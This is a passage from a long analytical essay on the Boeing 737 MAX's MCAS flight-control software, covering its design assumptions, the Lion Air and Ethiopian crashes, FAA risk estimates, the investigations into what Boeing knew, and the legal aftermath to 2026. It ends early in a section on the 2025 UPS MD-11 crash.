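MCAS could also repeat its command. The FAA (2020), in its review of the MAX before the aircraft returned to service, described how this happened. A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switch on the control column. But when the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, wherever it already was. If the pilots restore u degrees after each full movement, the stabiliser's error after n rounds is roughly

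error = n × (2.5 − u) degrees

A pilot who restores the full 2.5 degrees every time can keep the aircraft level, though the work is tiring. If the pilot restores only 1.5 degrees, the stabiliser moves one degree further out each round and is four degrees out after four rounds. The stabiliser is more powerful than the elevators, so pulling on the column eventually stops helping. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations the column became too heavy to move.

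Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had less power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. On other 737s, pulling back against a nose-down movement also stops the stabiliser motor, but Boeing had to bypass that protection on the MAX because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

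### The hazard rating and the four-second assumption

Aircraft makers have to rate how dangerous each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how reliable the system must be. By convention, a *major* failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a *hazardous* failure once in 10 million, and a *catastrophic* failure once in a billion. Under FAA guidance, no single part's failure should lead to a catastrophe. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn. Because neither rating was catastrophic, Boeing could rely on one sensor.

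These ratings depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would treat a false activation as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known emergency in which the trim motor runs when it should not. Boeing also assumed they would respond within four seconds, by trimming back or by using two switches to cut power to the motor. MCAS took up to ten seconds to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have to correct about one degree, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5.

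The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included nine foreign regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. Boeing had evidence against the guidance from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond.

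After the crashes, the NTSB identified another weakness in the assumption. Boeing had tested a false activation of MCAS on its own, without the other effects of a faulty sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the pilot's column to warn of a stall, and produces warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots would have to pick out the trim problem among these warnings. It also would not look much like a typical runaway, because MCAS paused whenever they trimmed.

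Boeing used an estimate of pilots' performance to justify a design that left them as the only backup. Suppose that 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a typical figure for a short-haul jet. Over those 14.4 million hours, the failure rate allowed by the rating, one in 100,000 hours, would mean 144 false activations a year. If one crew in 1,000 failed to recover, there would be a crash about every seven years. If one in 100 failed, there would be about three crashes every two years. Real sensors may well fail less often than the rating allows, but the number of crashes would still depend directly on how well crews coped.

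### Avoiding simulator training

One of Boeing's design objectives for the MAX was that 737 NG pilots could fly it without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The FAA eventually approved a computer course of about two hours.

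MCAS, a new flight-control function, could have threatened this goal. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and training. The description was technically accurate but made MCAS look less important than it was. Boeing has pointed out that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes calling it new.

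On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the pilots' manual, writing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

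Other people at the FAA had some of the missing information. Boeing says it told the agency several times about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff saw the new version working during test flights. But Boeing did not update some of the certification documents to describe the new version. The FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans, and in the following months it also delegated approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, a task it had originally kept for itself. The agency and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" on difficult features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The official deciding what pilots should read therefore lacked information about the redesign that some of his colleagues had.

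### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old when its pilots began reporting faulty speed and altitude readings. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a used one. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated the replacement, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing's installation test would have revealed the error, but investigators could not establish that the engineer had carried out the test properly.

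The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker went off at take-off and continued throughout the flight. He compared his instruments with the others, realised his were wrong, and gave control to the first officer. After they raised the flaps, the nose kept dropping. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for the rest of the journey.

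This near miss could have saved the next flight, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. It mentioned the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the systems related to those symptoms and released the aircraft. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) treats the incomplete entry as a reason nobody corrected the fault.

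The next morning's crew flew with the same sensor and did not know how the previous crew had survived. The table shows the sequence of events from the flight recorder and radio exchanges, which KNKT, Indonesia's safety board, first set out in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018).

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:20 | The aircraft took off from Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker went off, and speed and altitude warnings appeared. |
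| 06:21 | The first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed, then reported a "flight control problem". |
| 06:22 | With the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down for the first time. The crew trimmed back and lowered the flaps again, which disabled MCAS. |
| 06:25 | The crew raised the flaps, and MCAS started again. |
| 06:25–06:30 | MCAS activated again and again. The captain trimmed back each time and held the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. |
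| 06:31 | The captain gave control to the first officer, whose trim corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, and the recording stopped just before 06:32. |

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The captain had been restoring roughly as much trim as MCAS removed, but he probably did not realise how important this was, and there is no sign that he explained it when he handed over control. Once the corrections became shorter, the aircraft went further out of trim with each activation. The crew never used the cutout switches. For several minutes the first officer had been looking for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, which was a real symptom, but the deadly problem was the trim.

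### The nine contributing factors

The KNKT's final report, which World of Aviation (2019) reprinted in part, lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, not by importance.

Three concern the design. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Based on those assumptions and an incomplete review of cockpit warnings, Boeing and the FAA accepted a single sensor for MCAS, which left the system vulnerable to one false reading.

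Two more concern missing information. The manuals gave pilots no guidance on MCAS. An alert that should have shown that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft, because a software error had tied it to an optional display. More than 80% of the MAX fleet had the same problem. A working alert would have helped the previous crew write a more useful log entry and directed the mechanics to the sensor.

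Another three concern maintenance and record-keeping: the miscalibration at the repair shop, the installation test that either missed it or was not done properly, and the incomplete log entry. The last factor is that the accident crew did not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the calls from controllers effectively, partly because the situation was so difficult. But the investigators also criticised the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and found that similar weaknesses had come up in their training.

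The number of factors in each group does not measure its share of the blame. Without the bad repair, this aircraft would probably have landed safely that morning. But angle-of-attack sensors sometimes fail. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The maintenance errors explain why this aircraft crashed that day, but the design made it possible for such an ordinary fault to destroy an aircraft. The crew's mistakes mattered too, though Boeing had removed the information that would have helped them most.

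### The warnings of November 2018

The FAA made a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November, a week after the crash, and concluded that it had to act urgently. On 6 November Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that this could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. Boeing told pilots to respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that made this procedure compulsory. The directive was an interim measure until Boeing had a permanent solution.

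Neither document mentioned MCAS by name. An FAA manager had removed the name from a draft of the directive. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that a name missing from the manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to focus on the runaway stabiliser. On 10 November, after many airlines had asked for more information, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of.

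Dickson's reasoning makes sense for the few seconds a pilot has to act, but is weaker for the weeks of preparation beforehand. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not clearly identify an MCAS failure. It also left them without an adequate understanding of the system and required no training. In January 2019 Boeing was still proposing the lowest level of training on MCAS, which could consist entirely of reading.

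### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

According to FlightGlobal, the FAA completed a more detailed risk analysis on 3 December 2018. It used a standard method to estimate how many accidents the flaw would cause if nobody corrected it. The method multiplies the amount of flying by how often the fault occurs and by the chance that it ends in a crash. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the main inputs, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years. The result was an estimated 15.4 fatal accidents.

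The annual risk that this implies is easy to calculate:

4,800 aircraft × 45 years = 216,000 aircraft-years

216,000 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 14,000 aircraft-years per fatal accident

At 3,000 hours a year, that is one fatal accident in about 42 million flight hours, 24 times the rate of one per billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a result, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. He asked why the FAA had not grounded the fleet.

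One answer is that most of those 15 accidents lay decades ahead, in a fleet that did not yet exist. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service by March 2019. Even if 400 had flown throughout the 132 days between the two crashes, they would have accumulated only about 145 aircraft-years. At one accident per 14,000, the chance of a crash in that time was

145 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 1%

The chance rises to about 1.5% if the fleet's lifetime is 30 years, the lower end of the range in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. An FAA spokesman argued that these analyses tend to overstate risk because they use cautious assumptions. The estimate was also for an uncorrected fleet, whereas the FAA had already told pilots what to do. On these figures, a regulator could believe it was accepting a risk well below 1% for a few months while Boeing fixed the software.

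A 1% chance of losing an airliner full of people is still a lot to accept. More importantly, the estimate could easily have been wrong by a large factor. When the FAA made it, the fleet had flown fewer than 600 aircraft-years and had already had one crash. If the estimate was right, the chance of a crash that early was at most about 4%. This was a reason to doubt the estimate, though a weaker one than the 4% suggests, because regulators do these analyses when something has gone wrong, and among many aircraft types, an unlikely accident will happen to one of them.

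There was little other evidence on whether crews would cope. The fault was known to have triggered MCAS on two flights, and only one of the crews had survived, with a third pilot's help. Neither crew had received the FAA's directive, so the agency's decision depended on the assumption that pilots who had read it would recognise the problem and carry out the procedure in time. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one off". He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that what the FAA learned after the crash had not raised serious red flags for him, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene.

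Months of flying without another accident could not have confirmed the assumption either. By the rule of three, 145 aircraft-years without a crash would rule out only rates above about one crash per 48 aircraft-years, nearly 300 times the FAA's estimate. The FAA could have tested the assumption much better in simulators, by having ordinary airline crews read the directive, putting them through a false activation with all the other warnings, and counting how many recovered.

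### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, less than a minute after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor began to show an impossible angle of about 75 degrees, and the captain's stick shaker went off. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches and the captain agreed, so this crew identified the problem and took the central step in the directive.

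But they had not fully trimmed the aircraft back first. With the motor off, they had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel very hard to turn. The crew could not move the stabiliser enough. About two and a half minutes after using the switches, they appear to have turned the motor back on and trimmed briefly. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into a field six minutes after take-off.

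The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in December 2022, focused on MCAS and attributed the sensor's failure to a production defect. The US and French safety boards did not dispute Boeing's role, but according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, they rejected the production-defect explanation and considered the crew's errors a critical contributing factor. The report omitted the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

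The NTSB believes that the sensor's vane broke off when it hit something, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's investigators objected that nobody had found a dead bird or other physical trace near the flight path. *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings* reports that nobody found the sensor either, and that the search of the crash site was only partial. The missing bird is therefore weak evidence against a bird strike. The sudden jump in the readings fits the loss of a vane well, and the French board agreed with the NTSB. A bird strike is the more likely explanation, but it does not excuse the design, because sensors on the outside of an aircraft have to survive birds or fail safely.

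The disagreement about the crew is harder to settle. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB held that the pilots did not manage the emergency adequately and that the airline had not prepared them well enough. It also called Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX airline four months before the crash. The crew did leave the thrust too high, and reducing it would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, called the Ethiopian report an attempt to hide failings by the crew and the airline.

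Each side had an interest in the outcome, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is American. The US and French boards make a reasonable case that the Ethiopian report left out part of the cause. But their criticism also counts against the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying, which relied on ordinary crews to carry out the procedure under pressure. If this crew made serious mistakes four months after Boeing sent out the information, the directive and the message to airlines were not enough protection.

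### The grounding

Other countries began grounding the MAX within a day or so of the second crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA was the last aviation authority to do so. On 11 March the FAA told foreign regulators that it was supporting the investigation, and it received satellite tracking data for the flight. Analysts worked on the data until the early hours of 13 March and found that the aircraft's movements resembled those of the Lion Air flight. Wreckage then showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could activate. The FAA concluded that this evidence suggested a common cause and grounded the fleet that day.

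The FAA was waiting for evidence that the crashes were connected, while other regulators wanted evidence that they were not. The crash rate supported the second approach. Even if 400 aircraft had been flying since May 2017, they would have accumulated at most about 730 aircraft-years. Two crashes in that time is a rate at least 38 times higher than the FAA had estimated in December. Two accidents are too few to give a precise rate, but even before anyone had examined the wreckage, it was much more plausible that the FAA's estimate was far too low than that the FAA had been very unlucky.

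Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can always control the aircraft with the column. While reviewing the changes, Boeing and the FAA found another flaw. An extremely rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser, and pilots would have had to correct this quickly. Boeing added a check between the aircraft's two flight-control computers that detects such a fault and stops the movement without the pilots' help.

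## How investigators, Congress and reporters established what Boeing knew, 2019 to 2026

Crash investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia used flight recorders and wreckage to work out what MCAS, the software that pushed the MAX's nose down, had done on the two fatal flights. They could not determine from that evidence who at Boeing had seen the danger beforehand. Reporters, congressional staff and prosecutors pieced that together from 2019 onwards, each with sources the others lacked.

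Engineers talked to The Seattle Times on the condition that it withhold their names. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could demand records, and it obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Its staff also conducted about two dozen formal interviews. According to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), current and former employees contacted the committee through a web link for whistleblowers. But the staff never managed to interview Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing gave some of Forkner's most important messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, a month before the second crash, but the FAA and Congress did not see them until October.

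### What engineers told the Seattle Times

Around 6 March 2019, the Seattle Times sent Boeing and the FAA details of an article about MCAS and asked for comment. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four days later, and the article appeared on 17 March. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* (2020) reprints it. Current and former engineers had told the reporter Dominic Gates about problems in the system safety analysis, the document in which Boeing argued that MCAS was safe enough to certify.

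The analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most that MCAS could move the stabiliser, about an eighth of the stabiliser's nose-down range of just under 5 degrees. The version that airlines received could move it through about half that range in one activation. An FAA engineer said that the agency and foreign regulators had believed the 0.6-degree figure. The analysis also ignored MCAS's ability to reset and activate again.

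The engineers also criticised Boeing for letting MCAS depend on one sensor despite rating a false activation in extreme manoeuvres as hazardous. A former Boeing engineer said that systems with this rating typically need two inputs. A possible defence is that the rating applied only if the sensor failed during such a manoeuvre. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and an aircraft spends a thousandth of its time in extreme manoeuvres, the two would coincide about once in 100 million hours, ten times less often than the limit for a hazardous failure. But this argument works only if a false activation in ordinary flight was no worse than Boeing's milder rating, "major", and its severity depended on how quickly pilots reacted.

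Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, pointed out that the software could have compared the two sensors, or checked before take-off that the angle of attack was near zero. The sensors' readings already differed by about 20 degrees while the Lion Air aircraft was taxiing.

Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS. It also said the newspaper's questions contained "significant mischaracterizations", but did not identify them. Later inquiries confirmed that some of the certification documents were out of date. On 11 March Boeing had outlined a software fix that addressed all three criticisms.

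The engineers spoke to Gates after the first crash and before the second, so hindsight may have influenced their accounts. Documents written before either crash are better evidence of what people knew beforehand, and the House committee had many of them.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

On 1 November 2012, an engineer in Boeing's stability and control group emailed two company test pilots about recent simulator sessions that had tested a false activation of MCAS during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", the most severe hazard rating.

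The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about the system would respond fast enough to justify a rating of "hazardous", or whether Boeing should choose "catastrophic" because some would not. A catastrophic rating would have been a strong argument against using only one sensor, but Boeing kept the hazardous rating.

Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often crews would react too slowly, since one slow reaction out of two is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. But the slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, because even a 1% rate would have been a serious problem. In its internal documents, Boeing also made the lower rating depend on teamwork and on training pilots to recognise the failure. In 2016 Boeing got MCAS removed from the manual, which undermined the engineer's assumption that pilots would know about the system, but Boeing did not revisit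 the rating.

Boeing repeated the test result in six internal documents between July 2015 and June 2018. At least four *authorised representatives*, Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, wrote, approved or received these documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about the result, and Boeing noted that no rule required it to. The two most senior people on the MAX programme said they had not known about the result. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, learned of it while preparing for his interview with committee staff in 2020. He had approved the more powerful MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

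The engineers who set the rating misjudged this finding, and nobody shared it with the FAA or with their own programme's leaders. The committee called this concealment, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone decided to hide the finding. Boeing kept copying it into documents that many employees could read.

### The engineers' questions about MCAS

On 17 December 2015, another Boeing engineer, an authorised representative, asked in an internal email whether Boeing was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation" and whether the software made any checks.

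The same engineer became concerned again after a test flight on 13 June 2016, when MCAS kept undoing a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. Two days later an engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. One answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong for the kind of fault that caused the crashes. The colleague may have been thinking of a sensor that stops working altogether, which is easier for software to detect than one that sends a believable but false reading.

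On 16 June another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied on 20 June that it probably was not, but added that pilots who kept struggling against MCAS could gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. That closely matches what later happened to Lion Air 610.

According to the minutes of a meeting on 22 June, participants noted an easy change that would stop MCAS interfering during the test manoeuvre. They concluded that false sensor readings did not require a redesign, because other systems would also be reacting and MCAS was small in comparison. They decided that no further flight tests were necessary. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and pilots had considered repeated false activations no worse than a single one. It acknowledged that this reasoning was in an email summarising the meeting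 and not in the formal certification records.

The people responsible discussed the right failure but misjudged it, and wrote down why they thought pilots could handle it. The authorised representative did not tell the FAA about the concerns. If the FAA had seen the minutes, it might have asked for evidence that a crew could cope with repeated activations, particularly since the participants seem to have assumed the other warnings would help pilots, when in the crashes they distracted them.

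### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to have an AOA Disagree alert that came on when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A software error had disabled the alert on most of the fleet, including the Lion Air aircraft.

Boeing blamed its supplier, Collins Aerospace. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had itself tested the software in July 2015 and approved it without noticing the mistake. In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing sent Collins a report describing the problem. The next month Boeing decided to delay the correction until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger version of the aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to the delay.

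Boeing's report to Collins mentioned a notice to airlines, which Boeing wrote but never sent. Collins wrongly believed that airlines had been told. A manual that Boeing produced for Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked, a year after Boeing had learned that it did not. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the crash that October, and the FAA learned of the fault only afterwards.

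Boeing argued that the alert was not necessary for safety and that its senior leaders had not known about the fault. In July 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, told the committee that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

This is the closest the House report comes to evidence of a concealed finding. Boeing's staff knew that the alert did not work, prepared a warning, withheld it, and gave a customer a manual that described the alert as working. The committee could not explain why the warning was never sent, so that may have been an oversight, but an oversight is a less convincing explanation for a manual issued a year later.

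### The chief technical pilot's messages

Part of Forkner's job was to persuade the FAA that pilots of the older 737 needed no simulator training for the MAX. When colleagues asked about such training in March 2017, he replied by email, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." That June he talked one airline out of using a simulator, and in December he boasted to a colleague about how much money his efforts saved Boeing.

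These messages are good evidence of a commercial motive, but they do not show that Forkner knew MCAS was dangerous. The criminal case depended more on instant messages from 15 November 2016, in which he told a fellow technical pilot that MCAS was operating at low speed in the simulator and that he had therefore unknowingly lied to regulators. The colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. In January 2017 Forkner reminded an FAA official to leave MCAS out of the training material, and again described it as operating far outside normal flight.

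The November exchange suggests that Forkner did not know about the redesign when he first asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, though the House committee could not determine whether he did. Prosecutors argued that he knew about the redesign by January and deliberately kept it from the FAA. His lawyers argued that the simulator had been malfunctioning, that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining fraud charges.

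Until November 2016, the people who made the redesign had apparently not told Forkner, who was responsible for describing it to the FAA. Prosecutors alleged that he concealed it from the FAA after that, but they failed to prove it. His acquittal shows only that the jury was not sure he had committed fraud, not that he was frank with the FAA.

### Was there a "culture of concealment"?

This phrase names one of the five main themes in the House committee's report. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, chose what to quote from hundreds of thousands of pages, and were openly critical of Boeing. But most of the quotations come from Boeing's own records, so they are hard to dismiss.

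The staff's account also contains evidence against the phrase. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a presentation with two slides on MCAS, which would be odd if Boeing was trying to keep the system secret. The slides described the earlier, weaker version, but Boeing also says that FAA personnel saw the stronger version during test flights. The staff wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether the missing manual entry and the unreported simulator result were meant to deceive anyone or simply showed poor judgement.

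In February 2019 the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The review identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations of the rules. The committee reasonably took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. The finding also means that Boeing could leave the FAA uninformed without breaking a rule. The FAA had made this easier by giving up much of its role. In an investigation carried by the Bend Bulletin, *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, current and former employees said the agency had handed Boeing nearly complete control, leaving some key officials unaware of important systems such as MCAS.

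Pressure on employees explains some of the silence, even if nobody ordered it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Another Seattle Times article reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes describes a representative who insisted on stricter tests of the MAX's engine fire-suppression system. His colleagues backed him, but Boeing removed him from the programme less than a month later. None of the people interviewed for that article had worked on certifying MCAS, so the article is evidence about working conditions, not about the MCAS flaw.

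Other evidence does support the committee. The Boeing staff who planned in 2013 to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim also recorded that every new term raised costs for the company and airlines. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what US companies tell investors, found in 2022 that Boeing had publicly vouched for the MAX after the Lion Air crash even though an internal review had identified MCAS as a continuing safety issue. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

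It is therefore fair to say that Boeing concealed the broken alert, and it may also have concealed information in some of what it said about training and about safety after the first crash. But the decisions that made MCAS deadly are better explained by engineers' belief that pilots would cope. Because of that belief, they chose one sensor, accepted repeated activation and kept the lower hazard rating. The secrecy still mattered because it kept their reasoning from people who might have challenged it.

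### Flaws found while the MAX was grounded

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, until November 2020. In that time, Boeing and regulators re-examined much more of the aircraft than MCAS, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that new safety issues kept emerging. One was the rare computer fault that could move the stabiliser.

Another problem was in the wiring. Boeing found that some wire bundles in the tail ran so close together that a short circuit could also move the stabiliser. The company at first argued against moving the wires, because older 737s had the same layout and had flown about 205 million hours without such a failure. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one failure in 68 million hours, and that rate is 15 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA required Boeing to separate the wires before the MAX could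 fly again.

Boeing also discovered that factory workers had ground down some panels over the engines to make them fit, removing a coating that protected the wiring beneath from lightning. The FAA warned that this could cause both engines to lose power. In early 2020 Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks of many undelivered aircraft.

These manufacturing problems resemble what Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, had warned about in June 2018. He told the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. The Lion Air crash came four months later, but his email was about the factory, not MCAS.

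Nobody is known to have died from any of these faults. They were discovered because two crashes had forced a more thorough search than most aircraft ever receive. The older 737s with the same wiring had been flying since the 1990s.

### Consequences up to December 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also approve each company employee who does certification work on the agency's behalf, and it can fine companies that interfere with them. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report its 2016 change to MCAS.

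The law also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern system for displaying and prioritising warnings. The 737 was Boeing's only airliner family without one, because the FAA had accepted that adding it to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. When the deadline arrived, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still waiting for approval. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safeguards, including a calculated angle of attack to check against the two sensors. An engineer had proposed a similar calculated check on airspeed in 2013, but managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

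The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026. The new legal requirements had significantly prolonged the process, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

The criminal case against Boeing lasted almost five years and ended without a conviction.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the case after three years if it met their conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. |
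| January 2024 | Two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. |
| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty. |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor. |
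| May 2025 | The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the charge. |

In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. Prosecutors said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Their statement contradicts the idea of a company-wide culture of concealment, but Boeing negotiated the text with them and benefited from confining the blame to two employees. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

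In October 2022, O'Connor ruled that the people killed in the crashes were legally victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that an honest account of MCAS would have led to better training and prevented the deaths. That is a stronger causal claim than anyone has established for Takata's false test reports. It is plausible for the Lion Air crew, who knew nothing about MCAS, but less certain for the Ethiopian crew, who had Boeing's description of it and used the cutout switches. Simulator practice might still have helped them. When O'Connor dismissed the case, he wrote that he disagreed with the government's decision but had no power to overrule it. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an appeals court later rejected the families' challenges.

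The 2025 agreement created a $444.5 million fund to be divided equally among the estates of the 346 people killed, about $1.28 million each. As of 1 September 2026, payments were about to begin. The 2021 agreement had created a separate $500 million fund.

The many civil cases revealed relatively little about what Boeing knew. In 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in the US lawsuits, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Most then settled, and the remaining cases were about how much Boeing should pay. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

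In November 2026 the US transport department's inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German aviation site airliners.de. The auditors will examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risks at manufacturers, and how well the agency monitors the systems that manufacturers use to supervise their suppliers.

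## The UPS crash of 2025, and how most flaws are caught before anyone dies

In November 2025, the month the criminal case over the 737 MAX ended, an older aircraft that Boeing supported crashed after a part failure that Boeing had rated as harmless. UPS Flight 2976 was an MD-11, a three-engined freighter that McDonnell Douglas had developed from the DC-10 before Boeing bought the company in 1997. On 4 November, its left engine tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. The aircraft rose about 30 feet, cleared the airport fence and came down among industrial buildings. All three pilots died, as did 12 people on the ground, one of them 51 days later. According to Carrier Management (2026), UPS had moved the cargo onto this aircraft only hours earlier because an inspection had found a fuel leak in another one.

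### How a cracked ring freed the engine

An MD-11's wing engine hangs from a pylon, which attaches to the wing mainly at a front and a rear mount. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the rear mount, where the failure began. The mount has two lugs, thick metal loops that sit one behind the other, with a single bearing through both. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring called the *race*, and a bolt through the ball fastens the lugs to a bracket under the wing. The ball lets the joint flex slightly and helps spread the load evenly over the lugs.

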